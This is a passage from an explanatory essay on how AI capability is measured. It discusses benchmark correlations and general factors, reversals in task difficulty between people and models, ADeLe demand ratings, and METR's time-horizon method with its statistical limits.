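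Huang and colleagues tested only models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, not the leading proprietary systems of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. They acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

### Benchmark by benchmark

Comparisons of whole benchmarks cover more subjects and more frontier models, but they hide which items each model solved. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It works like a two-parameter item response model with benchmarks in place of items:

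expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's general capability, and a and b are the benchmark's slope and its difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these values together. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 140, but one has a slope of 0.1 per index point and the other has a slope of 0.3. The formula predicts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 27% on the first and 5% on the second, while GPT-5 scores 73% and 95%. The steeper benchmark separates models near 140 well, but it goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within 20 points.

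The index assumes a single underlying capability, but a model can be stronger in some fields than in others. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with an overall index of 155 whose mathematics scores are typical of a model at 160. A highly specialized model can be excellent in its own field and still have a low index.

How well a single number can summarize a model's ability depends on whether benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, for every pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. METR's figure was also 0.73, but it came from comparing models across tasks, not benchmarks across models.

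Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One sentence in its write-up swaps the two numbers, but the summary on the same page and Epoch AI's newsletter both give 0.79 for the same category. The small difference suggests that subject matter has a limited effect on how models rank.

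Principal component analysis combines benchmark scores into weighted sums, called components, that account for as much of the variance between models as possible. When Epoch AI applied it to the data behind its index, the first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model scores high on this general component by doing well on nearly everything. Epoch AI had filled in missing scores using the most similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

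The second component was barely larger than random numbers would produce. It gives positive weight to benchmarks on which agents operate computers or do office work, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognized the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The low group included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component reflects a model's relative strengths rather than its overall level.

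A second component can also appear when there is only one ability. In one example, five models have abilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 on a logistic scale. An easy benchmark has difficulty −2 and a hard one has difficulty 2, both with a slope of 1. The models score 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and nearly 100% on the easy benchmark, and close to 0%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% on the hard one. The ordinary correlation is only about 0.74, because scores rise first on the easy benchmark and then on the hard one. The rank correlation is exactly 1, which is a good reason to prefer ranks when benchmarks differ in difficulty.

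### Models of the same date

Most of these comparisons mix old and new models, and this inflates agreement. Suppose each year's best model improves at two skills that have nothing to do with each other:

| Year | Translation | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10% | 15% |
| 2022 | 30% | 30% |
| 2023 | 50% | 45% |
| 2024 | 70% | 75% |
| 2025 | 90% | 85% |

Across the five yearly models, the correlation between translation and chess puzzle scores is 0.99. For three models from 2025 that score 88%, 90% and 92% on translation, and 84%, 87% and 84% on chess puzzles, the correlation is zero. The yearly scores are evidence that both skills improved, but not that improving one helps the other.

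Epoch AI mentions this problem with its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Its data on Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, include only models released since December 2024, so their ranking can more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

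Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. He collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis. Across these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. To remove its effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component then still accounted for 77% of the variance, and the five benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.71.

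Models that do unusually well for their time on one benchmark thus tend to do so on the others. This is better evidence for a general component than the raw correlations, but 19 models is a small sample. The first of five components would also account for at least 20% of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so the 77% should be compared with that rather than with zero.

He also split the models by period and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks:

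| Released | Models | Share of first component | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialization, which began around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that the groups are too small to establish this. Three models can differ along at most two components, so the first always accounts for at least half the variance. For four models, the minimum is a third. Recent models also scored close to full marks on some of the benchmarks, and when scores bunch near the top, small chance differences can lower the correlation.

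Krakauer's other evidence for specialization comes from the correlations that remain after he removes the first component. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24. But if five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces the average down to roughly −0.25, even when there is no specialization. Among the positive correlations, harder mathematics correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). Krakauer calls these pairs reasoning and execution, but the first is also a pair of hard benchmarks and the second a pair of easy ones, so the curved relationship described above could produce the same pattern.

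Model size raises a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 types of reasoning task. The average rank correlation between task types was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters. Models that did better on one type of task usually did better on others, even among models of similar size, but size accounted for part of the agreement.

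With so many models, Kearns could also detect more structure than the smaller studies. His test for the number of factors (underlying abilities inferred from the correlations) suggested five before he adjusted for model size and six afterward. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and he suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size. When he included size and replaced the straight-line relationship with a logistic curve, he got two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36%. But the split was almost the same when he used the logistic curve without including size. The number of large factors therefore depended more on the assumed shape of the relationship than on size.

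If a single ability exists and developers raise it mainly by building newer and larger models, adjusting for date or size also removes some of the variation that the ability caused. The adjusted correlations may therefore understate how much abilities depend on each other, while the raw ones probably overstate it.

### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component, a "deep" one (a single ability) and a "contingent" one (many abilities developed separately). Even a perfect adjustment for release date would not show which is right. Models released in the same month could differ along one general component under the contingent explanation too, because a developer with more money, data and computing power can do better on everything.

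AI history includes both specialized and general systems. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialized systems on many language tasks.

The Epoch AI analysis treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and its models became unusually good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on every task, a developer's priorities should not produce this unevenness. The component is small, though, and a mostly general ability with some room for specialization would also explain it.

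Developers' spending may be stronger evidence. They invest heavily in industry-specific practice environments where models learn by trial and error, and they would have less reason to do so if general training were enough. But this spending doesn't settle the question either, because practice in one industry might also improve performance in others.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for unsolved tasks. If the general component is deep, an unsolved task should become solvable once general ability is high enough, even if no developer has worked on it, so a forecaster would mainly need to know the task's difficulty and the rate of general progress. If the component is contingent, the forecaster also needs to know whether anyone has a reason to work on the task and whether suitable training data exist. Commercially valuable tasks could then be solved quickly while obscure ones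 of similar difficulty remain unsolved for years. The Epoch AI author doubts that there is any limit in principle to the tasks developers can solve by working on them directly, so even if the component is contingent, a task that AI fails today may still be solved later.

Training experiments could distinguish between the explanations better than more correlational studies. A developer could train two copies of a model identically, except that one also practices a particular skill, and then test both on unrelated tasks. The deep explanation would be favored if the copy with extra practice did better across these tasks, and the contingent one if it improved only at the practiced skill. Neither copy should have practiced the unrelated tasks, which only someone with access to the training data could check.

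## Tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard

Developers train AI models in similar ways on similar text, so when models agree on which tasks are hard, the agreement may come from the tasks or from the training. People acquired their abilities differently. Suppose most people pass a puzzle test and fail a science exam, while an AI model does the reverse:

| Solver | Puzzle test | Science exam |
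|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 10% |
| AI model | 10% | 90% |

People do better than the model on the puzzles but worse on the exam. A single scale of ability can't explain both results if more ability always means a better chance of success, because people would need to have both more ability than the model and less. This is true even if the tests differ in how sharply the chance of success rises with ability (their discrimination), because the argument only needs that chance to rise on each test.

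Two AI models could produce the same contradiction, but the differences between them are usually smaller than those between people and AI, and easier to mistake for noise. Testing people also helps explain why every model fails a task. If ordinary people solve it, the task probably isn't broken, and the obstacle has something to do with AI systems or the way they take the test.

### People and models on four axes

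The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, began by adding human scores to Epoch AI's single-number capability index. It planned to add more axes to cover fluid intelligence and the messiness of real work, and in September 2026 it published a version with four axes. In its human scores, science and engineering graduates solved 98% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models had shown the opposite pattern, scoring higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

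In the four-axis version, each solver has four abilities and each benchmark has a weight for each ability. Human solvers form nine tiers: average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, committees of each of these three, top performers, and two levels of high-school student. Only 6% of solver-benchmark pairs have a score, and a typical solver has about six scores. Many different sets of axes fit so few scores equally well, so the lab added two priors. The first strictly requires some tiers to be at least as good as others on every axis. For instance, domain experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists. The second mildly favors solutions in which each new model in a family improves on the last.

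The lab compared several fits by how well they predicted scores left out of the data. The table shows how far each fell short of the final version, in units of log-likelihood:

| Fit | Shortfall | Different sets of axes found |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 | 1 |
| Three axes, both priors | 191 ± 14 | 2 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 109 ± 17 | 2 |
| Four axes, no priors | 107 ± 18 | 2 |
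| Four axes, both priors | 0 | 1 |

Fitting four axes without any priors gives roughly 90% of the improvement over one axis, so the conclusion that one axis is too few hardly depends on the priors. Which axes the fit finds does depend on them, because without both priors repeated runs produced two different sets. The lab did not report a fit with five axes, so four may not be the right number either.

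It named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, very hard mathematics | Above every human tier |
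| Agentic Capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but untested |

Two of these comparisons are less informative than they seem. On the science axis, the best model scored 81% on a set of chemistry questions where specialists with doctorates scored 43%, but the lab notes that such tests mostly measure recall of facts from across a field. The Legacy QA axis may not measure an ability at all. Nobody had run its eight most typical benchmarks on a model released after mid-2024, so the axis may partly reflect which models were tested on which benchmarks.

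The gap between models and experts in fluid intelligence also has little direct support. The lab's list of human scores includes no scores from domain experts or top performers on the three puzzle sets that define the axis. Those two tiers rank high largely because the strict rule puts experts at or above skilled generalists on everything. An expert chemist may well be good at visual puzzles, but these data don't show it.

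Even with both priors, four of the ten runs settled on a second solution. It has the same axes and fits the scores equally well, but places the human tiers on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence. In the majority solution, the best models have probably passed average people in fluid intelligence and will reach domain experts by spring 2027 if the recent trend continues. In the second solution, the best models are still behind average people in fluid intelligence but will soon pass every human tier on agentic tasks.

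In the lab's compensatory model, strong abilities can make up for weak ones. The lab also tried a non-compensatory version, but the fit did not converge. It therefore remains unclear whether better science and agentic skills could eventually enable an AI system to do tasks that people solve with fluid intelligence.

### Small edits and tedious tasks

Benchmarks differ in subject, format and length, so it is hard to tell what causes a reversal between them. Some researchers have looked for the same effect by changing only a few words of a task.

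Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivial. In one of them, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both take the third color. Can they all end up the same? They can't, and the proof takes some mathematics. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is an easy yes, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Models did worse on the easy versions:

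| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% |

The first two models date from 2024 and the last two from 2025, and the gap shrank from more than 50 percentage points to 13 for o3. The researchers then rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles, changing the setting but keeping the logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could often do the reasoning, but a resemblance to a famous puzzle led them to reuse parts of its solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop for 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Prompting the models to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

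Malek and colleagues intended the edited puzzles to be obvious to people, but they compared only AI models. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave 30 riddles and their edited versions to 100 people and nine models. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick.

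| Solver | Original riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 81% |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |

In the first two rows, the order of difficulty for people is the reverse of the order for models, which a single difficulty scale can't represent. About 91% of the models' errors on edited riddles were answers that assumed a trick the riddle didn't contain.

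But the models remembered many of the original riddles. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each complete 43% of them almost word for word when given the first 40% of the text. People had no such advantage, because the researchers excluded their answers to riddles they already knew. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. The second dimension here could therefore be familiarity with the originals rather than a difference in reasoning ability.

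The models did not use extended reasoning and were told to give only a one-sentence explanation, so the results might differ if they reasoned for longer. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat people on both versions, so the reversal had disappeared for that model.

AI systems also struggle with some tasks that are dull rather than tricky. Economists pay people to do such tasks to measure effort. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight of them, with 20 attempts per model and task. The models added three numbers of up to three digits correctly every time. But on average they correctly counted the zeros in an image of a 150-cell table only 27% of the time, solved six-by-six Sudoku 25% of the time, and copied a string of nine special characters correctly 37% of the time.

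Economists traditionally regard addition as more demanding for people, so the order of difficulty is again different for models. But the averages don't show how much the best models had improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of attempts, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. Across all eight tasks, Gemini Pro gained 22 percentage points between versions 2.5 and 3.1, and GPT-5.4 scored 21 points higher than GPT-5. Some of the remaining failures may come from the setup, because Belotti and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model used more than 2,048 tokens (word fragments), including its reasoning.

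AI systems can also fail at tedious tasks without lacking any ability the tasks require. When Malek and colleagues gave o1 a logical formula and asked which of four assignments made it true, accuracy fell from 100% on formulas nested up to four levels deep to 35% at twelve levels. Guessing would give 25%. The deeper formulas required more steps, but each step was no harder, as in the exercise made of ten additions.

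Researchers designed or chose many of these tasks because they expected people and models to differ on them, so the results don't show how common reversals in difficulty are. *The Shared Word* used Dutch word puzzles that were not chosen for this reason, and found that puzzles with familiar answers were easier for both people and models. Wrong answers from the better models and the best human solver usually fit only one or two of the clues.

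### Rating what a task demands

Researchers can rate what each task requires instead of inferring abilities from scores. In ADeLe (annotated demand levels), every question gets a rating on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* applies the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

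The scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Each level has a written description and three example tasks. In one classic test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The task could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated the tasks. On a sample that five people also rated, its agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

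A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale than on that one. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's abilities on all 18 scales form a profile that can be compared with a task's demands. In a simplified case with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Adding more models to the study would not change a model's profile, whereas in an item response model it could shift the estimates for all of them.

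To test the ratings, the ADeLe researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models and compared it with two alternatives that used the text of the questions. The table shows the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model solved above one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Predictor based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
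| A fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had their biggest advantage on unfamiliar material, which is what matters for forecasting. They worked less well for the strongest models. For o1, the ranking score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The ADeLe Team's summary of the work, produced with Microsoft, gives about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figures in the 2025 paper are 0.88 and 0.87, but these are ranking scores on familiar tasks, so the 88% may not be a share of correct predictions on new ones.

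The 18 ratings predict well, but that doesn't show that they measure 18 separate abilities. The ratings often rise together, and the paper reports that six of them predict almost as well as all 18. The table also doesn't compare them with a single overall difficulty rating, which would be the natural test of the single-scale account.

The summary also mentions a model that scores above 90% on some reasoning tests and below 15% on others. Some of these tests are much more demanding than others, though all are called reasoning tests. In such cases, a model that seems to lack an ability may do well at lower levels of it and fail only at the level the harder tests require.

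The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis cannot determine how many abilities AI models have. It works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable over time and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI researchers have neither advantage. Studies of language models have found one, two or three factors, with the one-factor and three-factor results both dating from 2023. The team attributes the disagreement mainly to changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

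This objection also applies to the Policy Lab's four axes, since a new generation of models could change them. ADeLe avoids the problem by fixing its dimensions in advance, but that means it can't show how many there are. If current models lack an ability that isn't on the list, the ratings will miss it. The first version of ADeLe covers only text, with no scale for navigation and little testing of agents.

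The team also considers it inconsistent to say that AI models have only one to three abilities and yet are "jagged". That argument is weaker, because models could be jagged compared with people even if tasks had the same order of difficulty for every model.

The profiles can at least show whether any listed ability has stopped improving. The Policy Lab tracked the profiles of 21 models, combining the scales into ten groups, and found gains in all ten with no plateau. Most trends were nearly linear. The best models had passed level 5 in every group, but the questions only go up to that level, so the latest estimates are extrapolations. The data left out Anthropic's Claude models.

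### Whether AI systems share an order of their own

A reversal between people and AI rules out one scale for both. It does not rule out one scale for AI systems, as the example at the start of this section shows once it includes two later models:

| Solver | Puzzle test | Science exam |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 10% |
| AI model | 10% | 90% |
| Next model | 50% | 99% |
| Model after that | 90% | 99.9% |

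A Rasch model with one ability fits the three AI rows almost exactly. The puzzle test is 4.4 units harder than the exam, and each new AI model gains 2.2 units over the last. General progress therefore leads to success on the puzzles too, although no single scale could fit both the AI models and the people. A forecaster who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the puzzles need an ability AI lacks and expect no progress on them.

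Evidence suggests that the order of tasks from easiest to hardest is much the same, but not identical, across recent models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares nine models on 193 puzzles written by people. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of all the puzzles, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 failed. If difficulty followed a single scale perfectly, GPT-6.1, the stronger of the two, would have solved every puzzle that Opus 5.5 solved. It failed 12 of those 139, compared with about 32 if the two models' failures were unrelated.

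Noise may explain some of the 12, and it may also explain why Opus 5.5 failed 15 of the 127 puzzles that its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had solved. There were 17 puzzles that no model solved, and many of them hide information in how they are presented. Only three of the 17 were tagged as riddles, although riddles were the largest category.

The edited riddles are a clearer exception to a shared order. Opus 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 23 percentage points on the originals but lost to it by 23 on the edited versions. The argument that people and AI can't be placed on a single scale therefore applies to these two models as well. Memory is a plausible cause, because Opus 4.6 could complete 43% of the riddles almost word for word and Haiku 4.5 only 10%. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many as Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the edited versions. So a model can remember a riddle without repeating its answer,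 and at least one model of that generation could already tell when the trick was missing.

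## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty for AI

A response matrix can't show how difficult a task is if every AI system fails it, but researchers can still time people on it. Suppose no system has solved either of two tasks, and qualified people need 40 minutes for one and 40 hours for the other. The second is probably harder, and a forecaster can use that information. Time also has familiar units, unlike the difficulty scale of an item response model.

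Human completion time is a useful measure of difficulty for AI only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Edited riddles and tables full of zeros are exceptions, so researchers have to check the relationship for each kind of task. A forecast for an unsolved task also depends on the relationship holding beyond the tasks that systems already solve. Most of the evidence comes from METR's study of software and research tasks.

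### How METR timed people

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three suites:

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data files, and write a script that does it |
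| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that trains a language model run faster without changing what it does |

Each task is meant to be a single connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

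METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app built for precise timing, because a few seconds of overhead would badly distort the measured time for a two-second task. For HCAST, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, with their screens and audio recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

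A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted AI performance better. METR later estimated, in a note on the method's limits, that ordinary means would have been about 25% higher.

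Leaving out failed attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. About 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced 286 usable times, and more than half of the attempts failed on many of the longest tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method for measuring AI models to the contractors, the contractors succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure too low because the pay scheme rewarded people for quickly abandoning tasks that were going badly and starting others.

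For 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, METR had no successful timed attempt, so researchers estimated the time from less formal test runs and from similar tasks. RE-Bench instead gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, so all seven of its tasks count as eight-hour tasks. An AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

### From times to a horizon

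A program scored every attempt by the 16 models. Where a task had a range of possible scores, METR set a threshold based on human performance, so that each run counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles an item response model in which log h is the ability and log t is the difficulty. But the difficulties come from human completion times, and the fit estimates only h and β for each model.

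The formula assumes a single scale of difficulty, on which tasks that take humans longer are harder for every model. If difficulty for AI systems were unrelated to human completion time, the formula would still produce a horizon for each model, but it would fit the results badly.

For OpenAI's o3, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes. Suppose its slope is 0.6 per doubling of human time. A 440-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(−0.6 × 2) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. Other lengths work the same way:

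| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 minutes | −2 | 77% |
| 55 minutes | −1 | 65% |
| 110 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 220 minutes | 1 | 35% |
| 440 minutes | 2 | 23% |
| 880 minutes | 3 | 14% |

The slope of 0.6 is illustrative but realistic. At that slope, o3 would complete 22-minute tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon would be a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

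The formula also gives a chance of success for tasks that no model has solved. For a project that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours, the same horizon and slope imply a 2% chance. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a horizon of 110 minutes would reach a month in a little under four years. Their own extrapolation, which used all the frontier models, had a central estimate of mid-2029.

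These numbers depend on whose completion time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. With o3's horizon and a slope of 0.6, the expected chance of success is 94% for a 5-minute task and 57% for an 81-minute one. Three AI models performed about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This is weak evidence because there were only a handful of issues, but it suggests that a horizon better reflects how long tasks take a skilled newcomer than how long they take someone who knows the project.

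### How closely success follows human time

Kwa and colleagues compared each task's average success rate across all the models with the logarithm of the time humans took to complete it. The R², or the share of the variation in success rates that a straight line accounts for, is 0.83 in their figure and about 0.80 in their text, which is high for such varied tasks.

This R² is high partly because it is based on averages. Each task's success rate combines about 128 runs (eight per model), so luck on individual runs mostly cancels out, and so do differences between models. If half of the models always solve a task and the other half never do, its average is 50%, the same as if every model solved it half the time. A high R² for averages therefore means that human time predicts how hard a task is for models overall, but it may predict any one model's results much less well.

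The three suites also differ greatly in task length. One reader of the study used METR's published data to calculate R² within each suite, and got about 0.27 for SWAA, 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. Leaving out the HCAST tasks with estimated times lowered the HCAST R² to 0.41.

RE-Bench can't test the relationship between human completion time and AI performance because METR rates all its tasks at eight hours. Even if human time is a good measure of difficulty, it can't explain why models do better on some of these tasks than on others. The reader could calculate a value for the relationship only because the recorded times vary slightly around eight hours.

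For the other two suites, the lower values may simply reflect their narrower ranges. Suppose average success falls by 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time, and other differences between tasks scatter the success rates around that line with a standard deviation of 15 points. R² then depends on how much the tasks vary in length:

| Standard deviation of human time, in doublings | R² |
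|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.27 |
| 2.1 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.84 |

In every row, each doubling of human time lowers the success rate by 7 points and the scatter is 15 points, so human time predicts a task's success rate with the same typical error. The prediction looks better in the last row only because the tasks there differ so much in length. These numbers were picked to resemble METR's, so they show that one relationship could produce both the pooled and the separate values, but not that it did.

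Alternatively, the suites may differ in something besides length. SWAA tasks are single questions, many of them multiple choice, while HCAST tasks require an agent to work at a computer. If the second format is harder for models, a line fitted to both suites will make the difference look like an effect of human completion time. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two suites, at about one minute.

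The slope is a better test than R² because a narrow range of task lengths doesn't systematically flatten it. If the difference in format had produced most of the pooled slope, the line should be much flatter without SWAA. Another reader reran the analysis without SWAA and found almost the same slope, −0.076 compared with −0.072, with an R² of about 0.5. Success therefore falls with human time even among the longer tasks alone, although success rates still vary considerably between tasks of equal length.

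METR included the short SWAA tasks because it needed easier tasks to measure models before GPT-4, which solved almost none of HCAST. Adding these tasks could have lowered R² if models had done no better on tasks that take people a few seconds than on longer ones.

Longer tasks may be harder partly because they are more complicated. The contractors also failed more often on them. The reader who calculated the separate values gave the example of a script that converts data between formats. Adding many similar fields could double or quadruple the time a person needs, but probably wouldn't affect an AI model's success as much as the formula predicts. If length and complexity rise together in METR's suites, human time can predict success there but still predict it poorly for long, repetitive work.

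### Letting AI results set the difficulty

METR's formula ranks tasks by how long they take people. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates difficulty from AI results, without using human times. It fits a single two-parameter item response model to results on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, with data for about half of the model-task pairs. A model counted as solving a METR task if it succeeded in at least half of its runs.

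The estimated difficulty of METR's tasks had a close to linear relationship with the logarithm of human completion time, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks that take people about 2.26 times as long, so a task three units harder takes about 11.5 times as long.

This is a fairer test of the match between people and AI systems than the fit of METR's formula, because nothing in the first step pushed the difficulties to agree with human time. But it reuses METR's tasks and human times, with the same wide range of lengths, so the pooling that raises METR's R² also raises this one.

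Liu and colleagues also used the line to predict human times for tasks outside METR's suites, including those in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real software issues that annotators had sorted into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. They report that the predictions agreed well with these ranges. This evidence is more independent, although it still concerns software.

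They also estimated that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's estimate of seven. The two estimates agree partly because the conversion from difficulty to minutes used METR's task times. If METR had overestimated the differences in length between its tasks, both estimated growth rates would be too high.

BRIDGE can't replace timing people on unsolved tasks, because it first has to estimate a task's difficulty from AI results.

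A more detailed analysis suggests that the relationship isn't equally strong at every task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results for 26 AI systems on a newer METR suite of 228 tasks. Their statistical model includes a difficulty for AI for each task and relates it to human time with a curve that can bend but never falls. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line in log time elsewhere.

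Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve on groups of tasks left out of the fit, it predicted success better than a straight line did. Most of the improvement was for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The way METR timed people may help explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If some tasks have longer instructions than others, part of the difference in human time has little to do with difficulty.

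METR's horizons measure ability well, even in this range. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own statistical model and found that they matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. But that makes a METR horizon an ability score expressed in minutes, and a system with a ten-minute horizon may not complete ten-minute tasks half the time.

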